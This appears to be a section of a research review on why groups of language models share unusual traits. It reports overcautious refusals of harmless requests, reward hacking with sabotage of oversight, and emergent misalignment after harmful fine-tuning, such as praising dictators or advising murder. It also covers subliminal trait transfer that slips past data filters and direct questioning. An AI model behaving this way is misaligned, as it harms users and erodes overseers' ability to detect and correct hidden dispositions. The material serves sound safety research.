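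A separate experiment supports the idea that accuracy depended on the map itself. Accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90 when Yang and Park inserted the true coordinates of every city into the model, but stayed at 0.17 when they assigned the same coordinates to the wrong cities.

They also repeated part of the work on Pythia, the real language models that van der Wal and colleagues compared across ten seeds. The task was to combine two facts about invented people, such as the city where someone lives and the country it is in. Copying a representation from a strong seed raised the weakest 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.22 to 0.40, while holding the same model close to its own earlier representation raised it only to 0.26. Results were similar at 410 million parameters, as long as the researchers copied a deep layer and kept the penalty light.

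This is strong evidence that two models can agree on ordinary text and still differ in a way that matters later. Before any copying, the bad models already had the same most likely next token as the teacher 81% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about clusters of models that share an unusual disposition, because Yang and Park measured a capability and all their models were small. The seed may affect dispositions differently, although experiments on emergent misalignment also find differences between seeds. Yang and Park also could not identify which property of a representation makes it good. Their best measurement, taken before fine-tuning, put only 7 of the 15 most accurate models in its top tenth.

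### How small variations could add up to a cluster

The grid of initial weights and data orders suggests that an unusual result can require a particular combination of accidents. A simple threshold model with invented numbers illustrates how such combinations could produce a cluster. It is based on the liability-threshold model in genetics, which explains how many small influences can produce a condition that a person either has or does not have. Each influence adds a little to the risk, and the condition appears only when the total passes a certain level.

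Suppose that training can vary in ten independent ways. One variation might be that certain examples arrive early, and another that some of the initial weights are unusually large. Each is present in 20% of models and has no visible effect by itself. An odd behaviour appears only in models that have at least five of the ten. The share of models that show it is

P = Σ C(10, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

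where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k variations out of ten. This comes to about 3.3%, or roughly one model in thirty.

The affected models have 5.2 variations each on average, so any given variation is present in only about 52% of them, and no single cause is common to all. Each variation still makes the behaviour more likely, since 8.6% of models with a given variation show the behaviour, compared with 2.0% of models without it. Someone with records of thousands of runs could discover this by comparing affected models with ordinary ones.

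With only three affected models, an average of one or two of the ten variations would be present in all three by chance, and an investigator could easily mistake one for the cause. With ten affected models, the chance that all of them share even one variation is under 2%.

The threshold also makes the cluster look more distinct than its causes are. About 8.8% of models have exactly four variations, one short of the threshold, and behave normally. The number of variations rises smoothly across the population with no gap at five, so it is unclear whether such a group is separate or only the end of a continuum.

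Small changes in the training recipe can greatly change how common the behaviour is. If each variation were present in 30% of models instead of 20%, the share showing the behaviour would rise from 3.3% to 15%. This could be one reason a cluster appears with one training method and almost vanishes with another, as happened with BERT, though nobody has shown that BERT's clusters arise this way.

Yang and Park's grid only partly fits the threshold model. If variations simply added up, good initial weights should still help a little when combined with other data orders, but the correlations are near zero. Perhaps the parts of a seed interact, so that a variation that helps in one combination does harm in another. Or the help may be real but too weak to detect with ten models.

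If clusters do arise by chance, the obvious way to find them is to repeat the training. At a rate of 3.3%, a developer who trained ten models would have a 72% chance of seeing no affected models. With a hundred models, that chance would fall to about 4%. But few developers can afford to pretrain a large model even ten times. Repeating the fine-tuning is much cheaper, and for McCoy's models it was enough to reveal large differences. In Yang and Park's experiments, however, most of the variation came from pretraining, so a developer could fine-tune one base model a hundred times and still miss a cluster that a different pretraining seed would have produced.

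## The view that developers' choices create unusual traits and descent spreads them

According to the third view, developers' decisions unintentionally give some models unusual traits, and later models inherit them. If this is right, the members of a cluster should share a developer or an ancestor. Someone with the training records should also be able to find the decision that caused the trait, whereas no such decision would exist if the cluster arose by chance.

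### Where specifications leave room

A specification shapes behaviour only where it gives a clear answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests that specifications don't clearly settle. They began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values. In one, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. A model has to choose between doing the task as asked and serving the business well. The AI models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, in which the user clearly favours one of the values. After discarding failed attempts, the researchers had more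 than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible responses to each request, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). An automated step then matched each real answer to the closest description. The disagreement on a request x is

D(x) = max over the two values of SD(r₁, …, r₁₂)

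where r₁ to r₁₂ are the twelve models' scores for a value and SD is their standard deviation. If half the models score 0 and half score 6, D is 3. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high, and found substantial disagreement across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests.

They then checked whether disagreement was a sign of faults in the specification itself. They used OpenAI's five models because OpenAI's specification was the only detailed public one they could find. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. When five different answers all fail, the rules are probably at fault. For example, OpenAI's rules require models both to assume good intentions and to withhold dangerous information, so when a request for such information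 could be honest research, a model breaks the first rule by refusing and the second by helping. Still, at least one model passed on about 95% of the high-disagreement requests, so disagreement more often reflects room for choice than a contradiction in the rules.

An unplanned habit could develop where a specification permits more than one kind of answer. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed every answer. Training against a specification that accepts both kinds of refusal does not favour either one.

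The judges also disagreed with each other, with each pair reaching the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged a model's compliant answer acceptable, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it factually inaccurate because it left out established theories. Such differences matter because developers can use AI judges to turn a specification into a reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a model trains on documents about a constitution, then on sample answers that follow it, and finally by reinforcement learning, with a Claude model scoring each answer against the constitution. Two developers could use the same document with different judges and reward different behaviour.

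Zhang and colleagues found groupings by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. This is what the third view predicts, but it does not show that specifications were the cause because, as the researchers point out, the companies also differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning data. Some differences came from outside the models. Claude 4 Opus refused unusually many biology questions because Anthropic runs a separate filter on it, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

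A cleaner test would change the specification and keep everything else the same. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model under four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological, virtuous and subordinate, with 1,000 examples for each version. Some versions are trained only on safety examples about harassment, or only on examples about illegal acts. This can show whether a character learned from one kind of request appears in others. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains 11 characters from hand-written constitutions into three different models, so a tester can compare models that share a constitution with models that share a base. These designs suit intended traits, but unintended ones are harder to study this way because nobody knows which sentence of the specification to change.

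### An outlier rule that cannot flag four models

Zhang and colleagues also looked for outlier answers. They counted an answer as an outlier if its score differed by at least 4 points from the scores of at least 9 of the 11 other models.

The rule limits how many models can stand out together. Suppose k models give the same unusual answer. Each agrees with the other k − 1, so at most 11 − (k − 1) = 12 − k models can disagree with it. The rule requires 9, so k can be at most 3.

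| Models giving the unusual answer | Most models that can disagree with each one | Can the rule flag them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | yes |
| 2 | 10 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | yes |
| 4 | 8 | no |
| 5 | 7 | no |

The published examples include several groups of two or three models. Three Claude models declined to write a grieving user a letter in the voice of the user's dead father, and a different three declined to provide simple homework code. Three is the largest group the rule can flag, so if a fourth model had declined either request, the rule would have flagged none of the models that declined it.

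Anthropic and OpenAI each contributed five of the twelve models, so the rule could never flag a habit that all five models from either company share, however extreme it was. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for clusters, because the third view predicts traits that run through one company's models. The rule most often flagged Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok's outliers included telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, while Claude's were mostly refusals of harmless requests.

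The rule found individual misbehaviour, as its designers intended. Lowering the requirement from 9 models to 7 would let it flag groups of up to five. The disagreement score D does respond to larger groups. If four models score 6 and eight score 1, D is about 2.4, well above the threshold. But D doesn't show which models disagree. To find a cluster, a tester would have to record which models differ from the rest on each request and check whether the same ones repeatedly do so together.

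### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The best-documented case of an unintended trait in a company's models is the habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI described in April 2026. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

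With GPT-5.4 the increase was much larger, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions called for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but they did not mention goblins.

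OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in roughly half. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, so outsiders cannot calculate how likely a result of 76.2% would be by chance, but the explanation that the reward favoured these words fits the other evidence well.

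The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but when OpenAI tracked the model through training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that the model learned a general habit from a reward for one situation, and that the habit strengthened when some of its answers, which now contained more creature words, went into later fine-tuning data.

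OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of both words, and a further search found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The public learned of this when OpenAI published Codex's instructions. Gizmodo reported that the instruction not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant appeared twice.

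OpenAI makes a good case that the reward started the habit of mentioning goblins, but it did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared. The evidence that GPT-5.5 inherited the habit from earlier models' answers is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.5's training began before anyone had identified the cause, so the same reward could have produced the habit again, though inheritance and the reward probably both contributed.

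OpenAI writes that faults normally show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement, but this one showed up as neither. People noticed it because "goblin" is a rare and funny word, and once they suspected a problem, they could count how often the word appeared. Still, several months passed after the first count before anyone found the cause. A habit of not mentioning mistakes would be harder to notice, because it has no such word to count and few users would enjoy reporting it.

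### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every goblin from the training data may not be enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues, from Anthropic and the research group Truthful AI, showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment goes as follows:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
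2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Take a copy of the original model, the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. For comparison, ask another student that learned from the lists of an ordinary teacher.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. Students of a teacher with harmful habits also gave harmful answers, including the advice about a husband in the article's title.

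In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) later replicated the effect in Alibaba's Qwen model. They also tested preferences for actors and politicians. Qwen students trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of their answers, compared with about 78% for students trained on numbers from a teacher told to favour him. A simple classifier could hardly tell the two kinds of teacher apart by their numbers, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

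The preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect. As a side effect, fine-tuning made Qwen less reluctant to discuss politicians at all, so a student can acquire a disposition that nobody gave its teacher.

#### Why a common base model helps

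Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why the teacher and student should start from the same model. A simplified version uses two weights, w₁ and w₂, both 0 in the base model. Suppose the model's output on the number task is 2w₁ + w₂ and its liking for owls is w₁ + 3w₂.

Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the teacher's liking for owls, since this raises the liking most efficiently. The teacher's weights become (1, 3), and its liking for owls rises to 1 + 9 = 10. Its output on the number task also changes, from 0 to 5, because the same weights affect both.

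The student starts with weights (0, 0) and learns only to match the teacher's output of 5 on the number task. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on that output, so the weights move in the direction (2, 1), and at (2, 1) the output is 5. The student's liking for owls rises from 0 to 2 + 3 = 5, half the teacher's, although training never measured it.

In general, write Δ for the small change that turned the base model into the teacher, and J for the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs being copied. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. One small training step on the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

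Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Whatever data the student copies, its first step never takes it away from the teacher, and it usually takes it closer.

A model with a different base has no such guarantee, because its weights have different effects. If the student's liking for owls were w₁ − 2w₂, the same training on numbers would have left it at 0. This agrees with the original experiments, in which OpenAI's models and Qwen did not influence each other. Yang and Park's models came from different pretraining seeds, which may also help to explain why the bad ones gained so little from imitating a teacher's predictions until the researchers copied the teacher's internal representation.

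If the argument held perfectly, a hidden trait could spread among the descendants of one base model but not to models outside that family. But the argument covers only a single small training step, while real training takes many larger ones, and later work has found exceptions.

### The limits of subliminal learning

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of a common origin matter for passing a trait from teacher to student. They used small Pythia models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a student as a clear case of transfer if it gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any comparison student.

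| What teacher and student have in common | Clear cases of transfer | Median gain in those cases (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between models with different origins is therefore real but usually weak, and the medians overstate it because they exclude students that did not beat every comparison. In OLMo, a second family of models, the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for the other pairs. Sharing initial weights gave no advantage in this family.

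When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text, pairs with the same base model no longer had a consistent advantage. Across larger models and other families, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer may not be hidden, because a teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability, and the student can copy that directly. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from them, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

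They also found that some models are much better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one. The 160-million-parameter Pythia influenced every larger Pythia tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. A developer who tests a model only as a student could therefore miss its influence as a teacher.

#### The dispute over fine-tuning methods

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank determines the number of independent directions in which it can change the weights. The researchers found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks, and none when they fine-tuned all the weights.

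The effect also depended heavily on context. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When they later asked the student about animals after the same instruction, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. This fell to 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with Qwen's usual instruction, so a tester using the usual instruction would have concluded that the trait was absent.

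Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim about LoRA. Because different ranks need different learning rates, they tuned the rate for each one, and found that transfer fell steadily as rank rose instead of peaking at middle ranks. After training on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the lowest-rank add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference with far more data, and high-rank add-ons did so when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights. They hypothesise that limits of this kind favour simpler solutions, and that these express the teacher's preference more strongly. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model.

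Subliminal learning is therefore not just a quirk of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is fragile. Whether a trait passes from one model to another depends on training details that records of model lineage rarely include.

Feng and colleagues also warn that direct questions can miss most of a trait, even when the tester knows what the trait is. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but still brought up the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers.

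Other forms of data can carry traits between model families more easily. In phantom transfer, a teacher that favours, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests, and filters remove every answer that refers to the country. Students from other model families can still pick up the preference from the remaining answers. Other researchers attribute this to faint traces in the wording, which people and AI judges can often spot if they read the data. Feng and colleagues report results consistent with that explanation.

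#### More than one generation

These experiments mostly cover a single step from teacher to student. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists persistence over several rounds as an open question, which matters for this view because the family tree from IBM's granite model ran to five generations. If each generation kept half of a trait's strength, only about 3% would remain after five. A trait would need something to renew it, such as a reward or repeated reuse of the same model's answers, both of which were present in the goblin case.

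If subliminal traits do persist, they may be detectable in a model's weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal transfer on seven new tasks and proposes a way to find a trait without knowing it in advance. The method relies on the idea that a teacher's trait changes a student's weights in nearly the same way whatever task the data covers, while the changes needed for each task differ.

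### Contact between deployed agents

A group of AI agents can also come to behave alike without any further training. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents, usually 50, all copies of one model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as support for globalism or for nationalism. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the others' current opinions and asked it to choose one to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The team tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

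The balance of opinion in a group, m, is the share of agents on side A minus the share on side B. It runs from −1, when all of them support B, to 1, when all support A. Nearly all the models fitted the same formula for the chance that an agent picks A:

P(A) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, h measures its own leaning, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A model with β = 2 and h = 0.2 leans mildly towards A and picks it 69% of the time in an evenly divided group. If 90% of the others support B (m = −0.8), it picks A only 8% of the time. A group of such models therefore stays with B, although every member leans towards A.

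A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so with a leaning of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the group would always drift back to A. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model leaned against. It mostly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered. About 60% of opinion pairs for the Gemini model and about 30% for the OpenAI model fell in the range where a group can get stuck on that side.

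Temporary influence can have a lasting effect on a group of models. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents whose opinion was fixed to a group of 50 copies of Google's Gemma. The 50 copies changed their opinion and kept the new one after the researchers removed the added agents. On another question, a choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents made no lasting difference.

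"Misalignment" is a strong word for this, because it means only that a group ends up on the opposite side from the one it would choose if it started evenly divided, and some of the opinions were as trivial as a preference for cats or dogs. The study never mixed the nine models, so it cannot show whether one company's agents would sway another's. The models also did not change. An agent taken out of a stuck group and questioned alone would answer as it did before, so the group is not a cluster of models with an unusual disposition as this report defines it. The copies do share a readiness to follow a majority, but they had it before they joined the group.

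Conformity could still mislead a tester who studies deployed agents. Two groups of agents running the same model could look like two different kinds of model because they started with different majority opinions. The tester could check for this by questioning members of both groups alone, and then again when they can see the other agents' opinions.

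## The view that different causes lead to the same character

According to the fourth view, models can come to share an unusual disposition even if they aren't trained on one company's rewards and data, as in the goblin case, and can't see one another's opinions, as the conforming agents could. A base model learns from the writing of doctors, swindlers, comedians and fictional villains, and it can imitate all of them. Post-training makes it write mostly as one character, a helpful assistant. It can still imitate the others, and a small change in training can move it towards one of them. Very different changes might lead to the same character.

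Researchers call these characters personas. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarises a version of the idea known as the persona selection model. Someone who does one malicious thing is more likely to do others. A model that learns to give one kind of harmful answer may therefore take on a generally malicious character and behave badly on other subjects too.

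If this view is right, the models in a cluster could come from different developers and have different faults in their training. An investigator who looked for a single cause, as OpenAI did with the goblins, would not find one.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, but only 6% were on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

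Betley's team also fine-tuned a model on nearly the same code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared. This fits the persona explanation, because the flawed code no longer suggested a malicious author.

Fine-tuning on harmful advice causes misalignment more often than fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made three datasets, one of bad medical advice, one of risky financial advice and one encouraging people to take up extreme sports. They fine-tuned nine models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all nine became misaligned with every dataset. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a coding version of Qwen fine-tuned on insecure code. The misalignment also extended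 well beyond the training subject, as 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

A reader of their forum post objected that this generalization is narrower than it seems, since people are asking for advice in both the training data and the test. The researchers replied that recommending a pyramid scheme is still very different from recommending the wrong vitamin. The objection still matters for clusters, because three datasets of bad advice resemble one another and are therefore weaker evidence that unrelated causes lead to the same character.

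Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a wider range of causes in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information about how to misbehave than a written example does. The researchers suggest that the model may already represent general misbehaviour, and that training only has to strengthen it. Some of the models mentioned another character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona.

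Learning to reward hack had a narrower effect. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by cheating on the tests for a piece of code. Models that learned to do this became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they scored 0% on OpenAI's main test of misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a website where readers vote on them. Training on the least popular answers caused more misalignment, but training on the most popular ones also caused some. Popular chemistry answers hardly suggest a malicious author, so some of the misalignment may occur because further fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training.

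### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out whether different datasets changed the same thing inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on a sample of pretraining text.

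The researchers gave the same questions to the original and fine-tuned models and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most. They tested each feature by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to, or subtracting it from, a model's activity while the model writes. If a feature contributes to misalignment, adding it should make the original model misbehave, and subtracting it should make a misaligned model behave better. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

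The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features are most active on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whatever subject the bad data covered. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned reward hacking, even though that model's misalignment score was 0%.

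This is good evidence that different kinds of bad data act partly through the same features. It is weaker evidence that they produce a single character, because the datasets raised different mixtures of the ten features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour. All the models compared were also derived from GPT-4o, so the comparison cannot show whether another company's models contain the same persona.

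Nadaf looked for the character in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's activity therefore came from the description of the speaker. These differences pointed in similar directions across four subjects.

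Nadaf then blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice had also shifted in nearly the same direction as one another, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

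However, the model with the blocked directions did not learn the bad advice either, so it had no narrow lesson to generalize to other subjects. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been post-trained. The character may have been there before the harmful fine-tuning, but it did not necessarily come from pretraining.

### Testing for a shared circuit

Two models can have similar internal activity but produce it with different parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether misaligned models also use the same attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in a text to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. On questions about other subjects, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial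 model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The researchers traced the important heads in each model as follows:

1. Take 50 questions, each with an aligned answer and a misaligned one. Record the model's average activity, h, as it reads each answer. The misalignment direction is the average difference:

v = (1/50) Σ (h_misaligned − h_aligned)

2. Give a question to the original model, but replace the output of one head with the output of the same head in the fine-tuned model.
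3. Measure how far this moves the original model's activity at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction:

R = cos(h_replaced, v) − cos(h_original, v)

4. Repeat this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers, and rank them by their average R.

If replacing a head raises the cosine from 0.10 to 0.13, for example, R is 0.03.

Three heads were in the top five for all three models. This would almost never happen by chance if every head were equally likely to reach the top five, but some heads may strongly affect layer 23 after any kind of fine-tuning. The three misalignment directions also came from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, which probably made the rankings more alike. Tracing the heads in models fine-tuned on several harmless subjects would have been a fairer comparison.

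The next experiment is more convincing. Haseeb and Tahir restored the top five heads in each model by replacing the heads' outputs with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. They compared this with restoring random heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

| Fine-tuned on | No heads restored | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
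|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So these heads contribute to the misalignment, although more than half of it remained in the medical model. The researchers also copied the outputs of the three common heads from one misaligned model into another and measured the effect on how strongly the receiving model preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones. On average, the copied outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads.

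The three models learned from different data and came to depend on some of the same parts, as the fourth view predicts. But they inherited those parts from the same parent model, and their training settings specified the same seed, so the result is weak evidence about models with different parents. The test would also be hard to apply to those models, because a head in one company's model has no obvious counterpart in another's.

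### One bad character or several

Weckauff and colleagues found that misaligned models can describe themselves in opposite ways. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one.

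When the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the legal and security models in the second group gave harmful answers to 92% and 97% of the questions, about as many as the first group. Yet when asked which of two answers they would give, models in the second group tended not to pick their own harmful answers. A tester who relied on models' self-descriptions would therefore miss half of the six models. The two groups may have different characters, or they may share one character and describe it differently.

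A draft paper posted on an online forum also points to more than one character. It compares steering directions from two sets of models, both fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One set learned to swear or give malicious answers, and the other learned bad medical, financial or sports advice. The draft measures how much a direction raises misalignment in the other set, as a percentage of the misalignment in the model it came from. This was 57% to 64% for directions from the swearing and malicious models, but only 12% to 15% for those from the advice models. If all the models had developed the same character, these percentages should have been closer.

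These figures are weaker evidence than the other results here. The draft is unfinished and describes the directions as mostly shared in one passage and independent in another. The two sets also came from different research groups with different training methods, which could explain the unequal transfer. However, two groups separately trained a model on bad medical advice, and the two models' steering directions had a similarity of 0.85, which does support convergence.

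Misaligned models might also resemble one another because they have lost the same abilities. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models from four families to play 100 different characters and answer a moral questionnaire as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, though fine-tuning on secure code also raised the share to 48%. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models from all four families gave more extreme answers and answered less consistently in the same role. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning partly damages a model's ability to play distinct characters, rather than only changing which character it plays.

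### How often separate runs would converge

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably training on insecure code causes misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code, and on secure code for comparison, using two seeds for each. The models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

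Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen model, were misaligned with both seeds. Three others were misaligned with one seed, and seven with neither. The first two may be more susceptible than the rest, but two seeds per model are too few to be sure. Misalignment appeared in 7 of the 24 runs. If every run had the same 7-in-24 chance whatever the model, about one model would be misaligned with both seeds, five with one and six with neither, which is not far from the actual result. Size is better evidence that some models are more susceptible than others, because both consistently misaligned models had more than 200 billion parameters and the effect was generally stronger in larger models.

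The length of training also mattered. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that was still aligned. In five of the seven misaligned runs, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point by step 8 of about 40. Two developers with the same model and data could therefore get different characters by stopping at different times.

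Bad medical advice caused misalignment much more often than insecure code did, affecting all 12 models. Stopping training early never prevented this while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. Some of the difference comes from the test, whose questions about harm and safety overlap more with medical advice than with code. Still, all nine of Turner and colleagues' models also became misaligned. Separate runs almost always converge on misalignment when trained on harmful advice, whereas most runs trained on insecure code do not become misaligned, and the seed may partly determine which ones do.

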